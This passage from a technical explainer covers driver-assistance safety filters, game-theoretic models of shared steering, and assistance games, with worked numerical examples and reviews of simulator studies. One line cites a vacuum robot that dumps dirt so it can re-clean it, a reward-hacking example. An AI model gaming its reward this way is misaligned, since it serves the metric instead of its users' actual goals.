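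Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the safety value V that must remain after each step. With γ = 0.9, V can fall by at most a tenth of its current value per step, so the permitted loss shrinks as V does and V never drops below zero. Inside the safe set, at least one command always meets this requirement, because the best command has a Q equal to V.

Take a car moving at 20 m/s towards a stopped obstacle that it can avoid only by braking, at up to 8 m/s². The stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, so V is the distance to the obstacle minus 25 metres. Assume that the driver coasts, the car loses speed only when braking, and the filter makes a decision every 0.1 seconds.

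The last-resort filter does nothing until the car is 25 metres away, then brakes as hard as it can. The smooth filter, with γ = 0.9, acts sooner. At 45 metres V is 20, and coasting for one step uses up 2 metres, which leaves exactly the required 18. At 35 metres V is 10 and must stay at or above 9, but coasting would reduce it to 8. Braking at about 4 m/s² keeps it at 9, because lowering the speed by 0.4 m/s shortens the stopping distance by 1 metre.

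The table gives the braking each filter requires if it first detects the obstacle at the distance shown, with the car still travelling at 20 m/s.

| Distance | V | Last-resort filter | Smooth filter, γ = 0.9 | Smooth filter, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | none | none | none |
| 40 m | 15 m | none | 2 m/s² | none |
| 35 m | 10 m | none | 4 m/s² | none |
| 30 m | 5 m | none | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
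| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

If the filter has had data on the obstacle all along and the driver never brakes, the braking at γ = 0.9 builds from zero at 45 metres to nearly 5 m/s² after one second and a little over 6 m/s² after two. This gives the driver time to notice and take over the braking, whereas the last-resort filter gives no warning before it makes an emergency stop.

Acting early also protects against small errors. Suppose the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and V does not include this delay. If the filter waits until 25 metres to brake, the car covers 4 metres before it starts to slow down, has 21 metres left to stop, and hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. A filter that starts braking at 45 metres has some distance to spare.

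The drawback of the smooth filter is that it makes unnecessary corrections. A driver who plans to brake at a comfortable 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop and can safely coast until that distance remains. The smooth filter with γ = 0.9 starts braking about a quarter of a second earlier, even though the driver would have stopped in time. "Minimal" can therefore mean intervening as rarely as possible or changing as little as possible at any moment, and the two filters differ on this. An experiment would be needed to find out which one drivers prefer.

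### The Princeton experiment

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of filter on 83 people in a racing simulator. The researchers, from Princeton University and Toyota Research Institute, call their smooth version a human-centred safety filter. Participants drove a powerful BMW around the Silverstone circuit with one slower Mazda to overtake. They failed if they left the track or touched the other car.

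The simulator's physics is a black box, and the filter represented the situation with 133 numbers, far too many for a grid. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate Q by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Training took more than three weeks. They put the simulated car into dangerous situations because a program that starts each run from a standstill rarely encounters any. A second network learned the fallback, the command that does most for safety.

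In practice, the smooth filter tested 2,000 commands on the straight line between the driver's input and the fallback, and used the one closest to the driver's input that passed. The researchers also tried searching all possible commands for the nearest one, but errors in the learned Q made safety unsatisfactory. The line search is the weighted blending of the previous section, with the smallest weight on the assistant that Q accepts. It addresses the main danger of blending, since Q should reject an average that leads into an obstacle.

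*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a remotely operated robot arm. The system applies the safety constraint after blending the operator's command with the assistant's. People who tried it in virtual reality reported more trust and less interference.

Oh and colleagues split their participants into three groups with similar driving experience. They assigned 29 people to the smooth filter, 29 to the last-resort filter, and 25 to no filter. Everyone drove unassisted for five minutes, then with their group's filter, if any, for ten minutes, then unassisted for another five. Before the middle session, the researchers told all participants only that an AI might help them. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction.

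The smooth-filter group had almost no failures. It left the track significantly less often than the unassisted group and had significantly fewer failures overall. It also did slightly better than the last-resort group, but that difference could have been due to chance. Collisions with the other car did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Oh and colleagues suggest that drivers who overtook in unusual places often missed the other car but then ran off the track, which hid some of the risk of collision. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that the filter keeps a car on the track than that it prevents collisions.

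The smooth filter was active for more of the session than the last-resort filter (30.3% versus 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 versus 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1). It also produced less jerky driving. Users of the smooth filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than users of the last-resort filter, whose sense of control fell from the first session to the second. The smooth filter's users were also more satisfied than either of the other groups.

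People preferred frequent small corrections to rare large ones, at least in a race, so designers who try to minimise the number of interventions may have the wrong goal.

Oh and colleagues go further and conclude that their filter does not compromise the driver's sense of control. The evidence for this is weaker. The unassisted group rated their control highest, and although the difference from the smooth-filter group was not statistically significant, a study with fewer than 30 people per group could easily miss a moderate loss of control.

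The placebo allowed a more convincing comparison, because the unassisted drivers thought they might be getting help and could rate an assistant that did not exist. The smooth filter scored significantly higher than this imaginary assistant on trustworthiness and competence. The last-resort filter did not, even though both filters used the same learned estimate of danger and had similar failure rates. Its abrupt interventions seem to have kept drivers from giving it credit for the crashes it prevented.

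The results also hinted at over-reliance. The unassisted group's average lap time improved from session to session. Both filter groups were fastest with the filter on, then slowed again when it was removed and ended up slightly behind the drivers who had never had one. None of these differences was significant, but the pattern is plausible, and gradually reducing the assistance might help. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) reports that people learned to race better with steering assistance that faded as they improved than with full assistance or none.

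The researchers chose a γ of 0.7 by trying the filter themselves, then let a program drive with ten different values. Higher values made the ride smoother but changed the driver's input more, and 0.7 balanced the two well. This value does not apply directly to other cars, because γ applies to each time step and the simulator ran at 30 steps a second. In the braking example, a smooth filter with those settings would start only about 2 metres before the last-resort one.

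### Filters in real cars

Two experiments with Toyota Research Institute's drive-by-wire test car show how much the choice of failure set matters. *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter* (Vörös, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines failure as any corner of the car crossing a lane line. It describes the car by its sideways position and heading, and uses an ellipse to define which combinations are safe. A car close to the left line is still inside the ellipse if it points slightly to the right. The ellipse is the barrier function, and the filter changes the steering only when the driver's input would push the car out of it too fast.

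On a closed test area, a driver tried to steer out of a virtual lane 3.5 metres wide. The driver could not see the lines and sensed them only through the filter's corrections. At 6, 8 and 10 m/s, the filter kept the car in the lane with a sideways acceleration below 2 m/s². The car sometimes left the ellipse because the steering and tyres responded more slowly than the researchers' simple model assumed. It still stayed in the lane because the ellipse is smaller than the actual safe region. Vörös and colleagues say that higher speeds would need a better model, so the results do not extend to a car at 25 m/s.

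*Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter that lets the driver drift, with the rear tyres sliding and the car travelling partly sideways. Ordinary stability control keeps the car well away from this state. The filter prevents only a spin, meaning a slide from which the car can no longer recover, even with full countersteer.

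In a simulated test, the driver applied too much power and too little countersteer. The filter removed up to 678 of the 856 newton-metres of rear-axle torque the driver had requested, and added nearly two turns of the steering wheel. These corrections were large, but smaller ones would have let the car spin. The filter also kept a real car within safe limits on a closed course, where the car's motors and steering imitated a surface about as slippery as snow.

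The drifting filter would therefore not correct a driver who slides sideways in a bend, while a filter that protects the lane lines would correct the driver firmly. Both follow the principle of minimal intervention, which determines how to correct a driver, but the designer decides what counts as an error. Toyota Research Institute, which develops Guardian, funded or took part in the MIT, Princeton and test-car research described here.

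### What the guarantee depends on

The mathematics guarantees that a car that starts in the safe set will stay there. This guarantee applies to the assistant's model of the car and the world, and any part of that model can be wrong.

The behaviour of other people is the hardest part to represent. A cautious designer can assume that they will do the worst thing possible, which gives the strongest guarantee and the smallest safe set. Oh and colleagues decided against this because an opponent trying to cause a crash can always swerve into a car alongside, so a filter built on that assumption would have made overtaking impossible. An ordinary road has the same problem, since any oncoming car could cross the centre line. The MIT planner's growing ellipses are a compromise, but they can also restrict what the driver may do. In one test, accounting for uncertainty about the other cars led the planner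 to block a merge that it otherwise allowed.

The model of the driver's own car can also be wrong. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports experiments with a heavy truck in which disturbances missing from the model affected the safety filter, and proposes a way to allow for them. Dallas and colleagues let their filter violate its safety condition slightly, with a heavy penalty, when the condition cannot be met exactly. This is sensible engineering, but it means the filter no longer strictly guarantees that the condition will be met.

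With a learned filter, the value function is an estimate. If the network rates a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable, the filter will let the driver enter it, and the proof that V never falls below zero doesn't prevent this. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the learned function is valid, which they did not try to establish. Their evidence for safety is the low failure rate on one track, in one car and in perfect weather. They had to restrict the search to a line, which shows that the function's errors were large enough to matter.

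The most serious weakness appears in the running example when the assistant's sensors do not recognise the dark object and the driver makes the same gentle swerve to the left as before.

Suppose first that the failure set includes crossing a lane line. As the car approaches the line, V falls and the filter steers back to the right. By the time the car reaches the line, it has moved only 0.9 metres of the 2 it needs, and the object is about 16 metres away. If the filter holds the car there and the driver cannot overpower it, the car hits the object. This is a bad intervention even though the filter fully met its own standard by intervening as late as possible, making the smallest correction and keeping the car in the safe set.

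If the failure set includes only collisions and the left lane is empty, the filter lets the driver swerve. This is the right outcome, though the assistant has no more information about the object than before. But if the driver is asleep and the object is solid, the same filter lets the car drive into it, which is a missed intervention.

If the assistant is designed to treat every unidentified shape as solid, a last-resort filter that can only brake would make an emergency stop for a patch of tar. At 25 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², it would start braking 39 metres away, the distance the car needs to stop. A filter that can also steer would intervene much later, because the car can still swerve when it is too late to stop. Moving 2 metres sideways at 8 m/s² takes 0.7 seconds, not counting the time to straighten up, so this filter could wait until about 18 metres from the object and then swerve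 at the limit of the tyres. Light braking from the start would be far better for an object that is probably harmless. A smooth filter comes closer to that, but neither a last-resort filter nor a smooth one compares the chance that the object is solid with the risk of braking hard in front of other traffic.

Another approach is to filter the assistant's contribution. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) limits the assistance by comparing how a barrier function would change if the human acted alone with how it would change with the assistance added. Giving no assistance is always an option. This is a useful safeguard against an assistant whose steering program is faulty. It would not help with the dark object, because the calculation can show that steering back is dangerous only if the barrier function includes the object.

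The driver's swerve is evidence that something is in the road, since alert drivers seldom steer sharply out of an empty lane. Yet these filters use the driver's input only as a target to stay close to, not to update their estimate of where the obstacles are. Vörös and colleagues leave the driver's intent to a separate, higher-level program. For the dark object, that program would have the difficult task of inferring from a movement of the steering wheel that the driver has noticed something the sensors missed.

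## Modelling what the driver and the assistant want

A safety filter requires information about what the driver is doing, but not why. An assistant also needs a model of the driver's goals if it has to distinguish an evasive swerve from a drowsy drift, or predict how the driver will react to a push on the wheel. Engineers usually express these goals as a cost function, whose value rises as the drive gets worse, and assume that the driver steers to keep that value low. They give the assistant its own cost function to minimise, and this is what it means to say that the assistant "wants" something.

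### Objectives as costs

A typical steering cost adds up four terms over the next few seconds:

J = Σ (q·e² + p·u² + c·a² + r·R)

Here e is the car's distance from the intended path, u is the party's own steering input, a is the sideways acceleration, which represents discomfort, and R is an estimate of risk. The weights q, p, c and r set how much each term matters. Only their ratios matter, since doubling all four leaves the best input unchanged. Squaring makes a 2-metre error four times as bad as a 1-metre error and keeps the mathematics simple.

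The driver's effort term reflects how tiring it is to steer hard. The assistant's electric motor doesn't tire, but designers still penalise its effort, to stop it from dominating the driver. In *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025) put such a penalty on an assistant that adjusts the car's speed during lane changes. With the penalty, in simulations based on recorded traffic, the assistant did less and the ride became more comfortable, but lane changes were less efficient and speed disturbances were damped less well.

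Risk is harder to put into a formula. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a controller for automated cars meeting at an intersection. At each time step, the controller adds a penalty of tanh(β(d_safe − d)) + 1 to its cost, where d is the distance to the other vehicle and β sets how sharply the penalty rises. The penalty is close to 0 when the vehicles are far apart and never exceeds 2, so a large enough gain elsewhere in the cost could outweigh it. The MIT planner's hard constraints prevent this. In *A game-theoretic driver steering model with individual risk perception field generation*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) model the risk a driver perceives. Their estimate depends on how badly a crash would injure someone and decreases with distance, and they fit it to each driver separately.

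How well the driver and the assistant each meet their goals depends on where the car goes, which depends on both their inputs. Each one's best input therefore depends on what the other does, which is the kind of situation that game theory analyses mathematically.

### A game with one number

Take the dark object again. Let y be how far the car moves to the left, with y = 1 standing for the 2 metres it needs to clear the object. The two inputs add up, so y = u_H + u_A. The driver wants y = 1. The assistant has not recognised the object and wants to stay in the lane, at y = 0. Each also pays the square of its own effort:

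J_H = (y − 1)² + u_H²

J_A = y² + u_A²

Setting the derivative of each cost to zero gives each party's best response to the other:

u_H = (1 − u_A)/2

u_A = −u_H/2

With a passive assistant, the driver would steer by 1/2, because steering further would not be worth the effort. An active assistant cancels half of the driver's steering.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of inputs at which neither party can lower its own cost by changing only its own input. Solving the two equations together gives u_H = 2/3, u_A = −1/3 and y = 1/3. The driver pushes left twice as hard as the assistant pushes right, and the car moves 0.67 metres to the left. Without the assistant, the driver would push less hard and the car would move further.

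In a Stackelberg game, one party leads by committing to an input first, knowing how the other will respond. A driver who leads knows that the assistant will cancel half of any steering, so y = u_H/2. The driver's cost is then lowest at u_H = 0.4, with u_A = −0.2 and y = 0.2, and the car moves only 0.4 metres. Leading reduces the driver's cost from 0.89 to 0.80, entirely by saving effort. This driver resembles someone who has learned that the lane keeping always pushes back and no longer fights it. If the assistant leads instead, the car moves 0.8 metres, further towards the driver's target. The party that leads therefore does not necessarily get its way. Authors also use "leader" more loosely. For example, the leader–follower controller that Provan and Sohége simulated applied the two inputs in turn, for a second each, which is closer to traded control.

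A team minimises one shared cost. If driver and assistant both want y = 1, that cost is (y − 1)² + u_H² + u_A². Each contributes 1/3, so y = 2/3. The driver feels assistance through the wheel, and the car moves twice as far as in the Nash case with half the driver's effort. A team can also compromise between conflicting targets by minimising J_H + J_A. Each then steers left by 0.2, and the car moves 0.4 metres. This solution is Pareto optimal: no other pair of inputs would lower one party's cost without raising the other's.

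| Case | u_H | u_A | y | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 m |
| Stackelberg, driver leads | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 m |
| Stackelberg, assistant leads | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 m |
| Team, both want y = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 m |
| Team, compromise | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 m |

Both parties have lower costs under the compromise than at the Nash equilibrium (0.40 against 0.89 for the driver, and 0.20 against 0.22 for the assistant), because they no longer waste effort opposing each other. But none of the five cases moves the car the full 2 metres. If path error counts ten times as much as effort, the team that wants y = 1 moves the car 1.9 metres. In the Nash case, where the two parties disagree, the same change makes them push against each other much harder. The driver pushes left with 5.2 and the assistant right with 4.8, and the car still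 moves less than a metre.

### From one number to a moving car

Each steering input changes the situation in which the next one acts. A differential game describes this with an equation for the car's motion and a cost function for each player. Wang and colleagues trace the use of game theory for drivers and automation to 2011. Some early work treated the driver as an opponent and calculated the steering that would do most to defeat a stability controller. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, by Na and Cole, compares the Nash, Stackelberg and team versions of the game for a collision avoidance system that adds its own steering angle to the driver's.

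Their car model tracks sideways speed, rate of turn, sideways position and heading, along with a running total of sideways position. Together these make up the state x, which changes every hundredth of a second:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B_1·δ_1(k) + B_2·δ_2(k)

Here δ_1 is the driver's steering angle and δ_2 is the assistant's. The matrix A describes how the car moves without steering, and B_1 and B_2 describe the effects of δ_1 and δ_2. Each party has a target path for the next two seconds. Each party's cost function adds up the squared errors in position, heading and accumulated position, plus the square of its own steering angle.

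Each party's best response is now a sequence of 200 steering angles that depends on the car's current state, that party's target path and the other party's 200 angles. Substituting one response into the other gives the Nash solution, as in the game with one number. Each party applies only its first angle and then repeats the calculation. The result is a feedback law for each party, a formula that converts the car's state and the two target paths into a steering angle.

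The driver's formula contains the assistant's target path, so the model assumes that the driver knows this path. Na and Cole suggest that torque on the steering wheel could convey the path to the driver. That is doubtful, given Vreugdenhil and colleagues' point that force conveys only what the assistant is doing now.

In their simulation, an obstacle such as a pedestrian suddenly appears ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. The assistant starts a lane change to the left while the driver steers to the right. When both weight path errors equally and each ignores the other, their steering angles cancel and the car continues down the middle. At the Nash equilibrium, the car also continues down the middle, but each party steers more to make up for the other. With the driver as leader, the car ends up nearer the assistant's path, as the simple game predicts. In the team version, neither party steers,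 so the car goes straight on.

So in three of these four cases the car heads straight for the pedestrian, and in the team version the driver wouldn't feel any disagreement at the wheel. This result follows correctly from the costs, which include two target paths but not the pedestrian. It is the same problem as averaging two safe swerves, but here it lies in the objective. Na and Cole devised the scenario to study driver behaviour, not to propose a controller, but an assistant designed with these costs would have the same problem. The conflict itself is realistic. Na and Cole cite a simulator experiment by Katzourakis and colleagues in which drivers steered against an automatic intervention.

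### Handing over by changing the weights

A differential game can also govern the return of control to a driver after a stretch of automated driving. Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, let both parties apply torque to one steering wheel and follow the same path. During the takeover, the system does not scale the torques. It changes how heavily each party's cost counts tracking errors:

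Q_D = α·Q_D,max and Q_A = (1 − α)·Q_A,max

Q_D and Q_A are the weight matrices for the driver and the assistant. At α = 0 the assistant does all the tracking, and at α = 1 the driver does all of it.

A version with one variable shows how the feedback laws depend on each other. Let e be the distance from the path, and let the two inputs add up to its rate of change. Each party pays q·e² plus its own squared effort, summed over time. The best feedback laws are u_H = −p_H·e and u_A = −p_A·e, where

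p_H² + 2·p_H·p_A = q_H

p_A² + 2·p_A·p_H = q_A

Each equation contains both unknowns, so how firmly the driver steers depends on how firmly the assistant steers. In the full model, p_H and p_A become matrices, and a computer solves the corresponding coupled Riccati equations backwards from the end of the planning period.

Suppose the two weights always add up to 3. When one party has all the weight, it corrects errors with a strength of √3 (about 1.73). Halfway through the takeover, each has a weight of 1.5 and a strength of 0.71, for a combined strength of 1.41. This is weaker than the correction by one party with all the weight, because each now leaves part of the work to the other. Steering can therefore become less firm partway through a takeover even if the weights change smoothly.

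Shehmar and colleagues compared six ways of changing α, including a sudden switch, a steady rise, an equal split and an adaptive rule of their own:

α = 1 − min(0.5 + k_1·|ε_y| + k_2·|ε_ψ|, 1)

where ε_y and ε_ψ are the errors in position and heading, and the constants k_1 and k_2 set how strongly the rule reacts to them. In a simulated double lane change at 120 km/h, the equal split reduced the total error by about 11% compared with the sudden switch, and the adaptive rule reduced it by a further 14%. For one driver model, the adaptive rule also cut the range of steering input from between −3.2 and +2.1 to between −1.8 and +1.0.

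These figures are weak evidence about real takeovers. Ten drivers aged 23 to 32 followed a set path in a simulator, and the researchers estimated each driver's weights from the recordings. Computer models with those weights then performed the takeovers, so nobody felt the assistant's torque or had to get back into the task after looking away. The comparison is also biased towards the adaptive rule. Its α never exceeds 0.5 during the transition, so the assistant keeps at least half its maximum weight until the end. The measure of total error includes the driver's steering, so a rule that leaves more of the steering to the assistant tends to score better. Shehmar and colleagues plan tests in which people share control with the system.

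### Do drivers steer like this?

People can reach an equilibrium without calculating it, which helps answer the serious objection that nobody solves coupled equations while swerving around an object. In the game with one number, suppose the driver and the assistant each react to the other's last push, starting from a passive assistant. The driver's input goes from 0.5 to 0.625 to 0.656 and approaches the Nash value of 0.667. The driver only has to push harder when the car moves less than intended. This defence suits Nash models better than Stackelberg models, since a Stackelberg leader has to know the assistant's response beforehand. The process also takes several rounds, and an emergency may be over by then.

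Experiments give the Nash model some support. In *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior*, Na and Cole (2021) had six people drive a fixed simulator while an automated controller intervened in the steering. They then fitted the weights in the Nash model to each person's steering. The model reproduced the general trend and did better than the classic model of driver steering. They studied the Stackelberg model only in simulation.

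In a less one-sided statistical comparison, *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* (Na and Cole, 2022) found that the Nash model fitted significantly better for three of six drivers and about equally well for the other three. Na, Cole and Li (2022) tested two Nash-type models on six drivers whose car made automated lane changes. Both models captured the trend but were less accurate in reproducing two drivers' overshoot and oscillation. Adding a model of the arm muscles improved the fit, which suggests that some steering behaviour that looks strategic comes from the mechanics of the body.

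In the largest of these studies, Guo and colleagues fitted their model to 30 drivers in a simulator, and its prediction errors were lower than those of the models they compared it with. The model combines a Nash game with perceived risk, so the overall result does not show how much the game contributed.

At least some drivers probably take the assistant's steering into account. The experiments can't show that they do so in the way the theory describes, because a simple habit of resisting unexpected forces could produce much the same steering. Designers may not need to know which explanation is right, as long as the assistant can predict that pushing harder will make the driver push harder too. But the researchers fitted the weights after the drive, and an assistant would have to estimate them during it.

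### Assistance games

In the games so far, the designer has given the assistant its own target, which can be wrong. In the running example, the conflict arises only because the assistant's target is to stay in a lane that is blocked. An assistance game removes the separate target. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both observe the situation and each other's actions.

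Applied to a car, the argument assumes that the assistant should serve the driver's objective, which is different from adopting that objective as its own. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee should help them get it, not want coffee itself.

The next premise is that the assistant does not know the driver's objective. Designers can't write it down in advance because drivers differ and a plausible formula can go wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a vacuum robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, and so keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. A reward for staying in the lane also seems plausible, but it fails when the lane is blocked and the car needs to leave it.

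Finally, the driver's behaviour is evidence of the objective. If all this is right, the assistant should treat the objective as unknown and help while learning about it from what the driver does. In the game with one number, suppose θ can be only 0 or 1. A driver who wants 0 has no reason to steer, so any deliberate steering to the left shows that θ = 1. The assistant then switches from pushing right to pushing left, and the outcome changes from the Nash result to the team result. The car moves 1.33 metres instead of 0.67, with half the effort from the driver.

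The premise about behaviour is the weakest of them as a factual claim. A sleeping driver's drift says nothing about what the driver wants, and even purposeful steering can fit several objectives. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that there is a limit to what a robot can learn in one step if it assumes that the human acts as though alone. The same arithmetic applies to a car. Suppose the driver wants either to move into the left lane for good or just to get past the object, on whichever side. The assistant gives the first possibility a probability of 25%. A driver who wants the left lane will always steer left, while a driver who just wants to get past will do so half the time. After the driver steers left, the probability of the first goal is

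0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The driver has already given the clearest signal available, but the assistant still assigns a higher probability to the driver only wanting to pass the object, and it may steer back to the right once they have passed it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac overcome this limit with a robot that treats actions as deliberate messages from someone who knows the robot is watching. In a simulated block-building task, a robot that took actions literally could build the wrong shape whatever the human did. People in an assistance game have an incentive to send such messages. In larger problems that Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved by computer in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the simulated human did teach the robot, and the human got more reward when the robot expected this. A driver might plausibly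 exaggerate a lane change so that the assistant understands it, but this kind of signalling is much less plausible when the driver has two seconds to avoid an object.

Computing good strategies is also difficult. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, earlier studies mostly used small grid worlds with around ten or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for both parties to learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated rounds. Because the guarantee applies to total performance over many rounds, it would be more useful for learning how a commuter likes to take bends than for handling the dark object, which the car meets only once.

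### Speeding drivers and people outside the car

Suppose the driver likes to drive at 30 m/s on a road with a limit of 25 m/s. An assistant that learns from behaviour will correctly conclude that this driver values saving time more than obeying the limit, and it will help the driver to speed. More accurate inference would only make it better at this, because the problem is the assumption that the assistant should serve the driver's objective.

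Some drivers who speed also want to arrive alive and underestimate the danger, so a defender of assistance games could reply that their speeding is misleading evidence of what they want. Other drivers understand the risk and accept it, and much of that risk falls on other people. Driving 10 kilometres at 30 m/s instead of 25 m/s saves 67 seconds. With braking of 8 m/s², a car doing 25 m/s stops in 39 metres. A car doing 30 m/s that starts to brake at the same point is still moving at about 17 m/s (60 km/h) after 39 metres, and would hit a pedestrian standing 40 metres away.

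A designer can deal with speeding by adding a speed limit that the assistant must respect whatever it learns about the driver. The assistant then no longer serves only the driver's objective, and someone other than the driver has to choose the limit. Whether the assistant should also overrule a driver who insists on speeding depends on who should have final authority.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the problem as one of aligning a robot with the humans in its environment, but their formal game has only one human. If that human is the driver, pedestrians count only as far as the driver cares about them, and an impatient driver may care very little about their safety. They suggest an extension in which the robot serves a group of people with competing objectives. This would require a way to weigh one person's interests against another's, which the robot cannot learn from the driver's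 behaviour because the driver is one of the competing parties.

Engineers can put other people's interests directly into the cost function. The lane-change assistant of Wu and colleagues is designed to steady the speed of the vehicle behind, whose driver controls neither input. A term for the danger to a pedestrian would work the same way. The assistant wouldn't have to learn from anyone's behaviour that pedestrians want to avoid being hit, but the designer would still have to decide how much weight to give the term.

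The driver may misunderstand an assistant that takes others into account. In the game with one number, someone might be standing in the left lane, unseen by the driver. If the assistant has the same goal as the driver, y = 1, but adds a cost of 3y² for the danger to that person, the Nash equilibrium is u_H = 2/3, u_A = −1/3 and y = 1/3. This is the same equilibrium as for the assistant whose only goal was to stay in its lane, so the driver feels the same push in both cases.

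A sensible design would let the assistant learn preferences that concern only the people in the car, such as how fast to take a bend, and would fix in advance how much weight to give other people's safety. Driving preferences cannot always be separated from other people's safety, however. Cutting a left-hand bend is a matter of taste on an empty road, but it endangers an oncoming cyclist.

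## How the assistant models the driver

A driver who cuts a left-hand bend in front of an oncoming cyclist may be reckless, or may not have seen the cyclist. A warning might be enough for a driver who has not seen the cyclist, but it would give a reckless driver no new information. To distinguish the two, the assistant needs a partner model that covers more than the driver's goals.

A full partner model covers what the driver wants, what they have seen, how they will act and how they will react to a correction. In the example of the dark object, the driver wants to avoid a crash, has seen something the assistant's sensors did not recognise, is about to move 2 metres to the left, and will push harder if the steering wheel pushes back.

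An assistant can be wrong about one aspect of the driver and right about the rest. Suppose the driver steers left without having seen a car in the left lane. If the assistant models only what the driver wants, it can explain the steering only by inferring that the driver does not mind hitting the other car.

The assistant has especially hard work estimating what the driver has seen, because no sensor measures it. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to infer it from the driver's actions in the first seconds after an automated system hands back control. Their simulated driver misjudges the distance to other vehicles by a random error that grows with distance up to a limit. It also gives extra weight to objects that approach fast and acts after a delay. During a takeover, the system keeps many candidate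 settings for these three limitations and favours the ones that best predict the driver's latest steering and pedal movements.

In a test with 41 drivers, which linked a real vehicle to a simulation, the adaptive model flagged more of the hazardous takeovers than models with fixed settings did, and flagged them earlier. Its estimates also rose and fell with measurements of the drivers' eye movements, which is good evidence that steering and pedal movements reveal something about perception. However, the model represents poor perception only as an imprecise sense of the distance to a vehicle, so it does not cover drivers who have not noticed the vehicle at all.

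### Optimal, noisy, shallow and learned drivers

To infer what a driver wants from what the driver does, the assistant needs a rule that connects the two. The simplest rule is that the driver always chooses the input with the lowest cost. In the one-number game from the previous section, a driver who wants the car to move by θ steers by θ/2 when the assistant is passive. If the driver steers by 0.3, an assistant that assumes an optimal driver concludes that θ is 0.6, or 1.2 metres. If the driver actually wanted to move the full 2 metres but steered clumsily, the assistant would help the driver reach the wrong place, because its rule excludes steering errors.

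A noisily rational driver usually chooses good inputs but sometimes chooses worse ones. The probability of an input u falls as its cost J rises:

P(u | θ) ∝ exp(−β·J(u, θ))

Here β sets how reliable the driver is. The driver steers at random when β = 0 and optimally when β is very high. With β = 10, an input of 0.3 is 2.7 times as likely from a driver who wants to move by 1 as from a driver who wants to stay in the lane. With β = 1 it is only 1.1 times as likely, so the same input gives the assistant almost no information about the driver's goal. The designer has to guess β or estimate it from the same steering that the assistant uses to infer the goal.

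Other models limit how far the driver reasons about the assistant. In a level-k model, the simplest driver steers as if the assistant did not exist. The next driver responds to an assistant that expects the simplest driver, and so on. In the game with one number, the first three drivers steer by 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656. These numbers appeared earlier as successive rounds of adjustment towards the Nash equilibrium, but here they describe different people. An assistant would have difficulty telling the last two apart, because ordinary unsteadiness at the wheel could easily exceed the difference of 0.03 between them.

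A learned model is instead fitted to the recorded behaviour of real drivers. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) uses data from pairs of people who wore virtual-reality headsets and drove through the same simulated intersection. The simulator recorded their steering, pedal use, and hand and head movements about 18 times a second. Such data can capture habits that theorists have not described.

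Learned models are weakest where examples are scarce, as in emergencies. Sun and colleagues cite a neural network that predicted whether, when and how well drivers would take over, with accuracies of 83–96%. In another study they cite, which covered only the first three seconds after a takeover, a model classified control as good or bad with an F1 score of only 64%. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

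### Two explanations for one swerve

Bayesian inference combines a model of the driver's behaviour with what the assistant knew beforehand. Suppose that the car starts to move left near the dark object and the assistant considers two hypotheses. The driver is either drifting, with a prior probability of 0.9, or avoiding something, with a prior probability of 0.1. The assistant then detects a firm steering input. A drifting driver makes one with a probability of 0.05, and an avoiding driver with a probability of 0.8. The probability of avoidance becomes

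(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

Because the driver moved the wheel once, the probability that they are avoiding an object has risen from 10% to 64%, although the sensors still do not recognise the object. The safety filters described earlier do not make this inference.

The best correction depends on these probabilities and on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose steering back does 1 unit of harm if the driver is avoiding a solid object, and doing nothing does 1 unit of harm if the driver is drifting. Before the firm input, the expected harm is 0.1 from steering back and 0.9 from doing nothing, so the assistant should steer back. Afterwards, it is 0.64 from steering back and 0.36 from doing nothing, so the assistant should do nothing.

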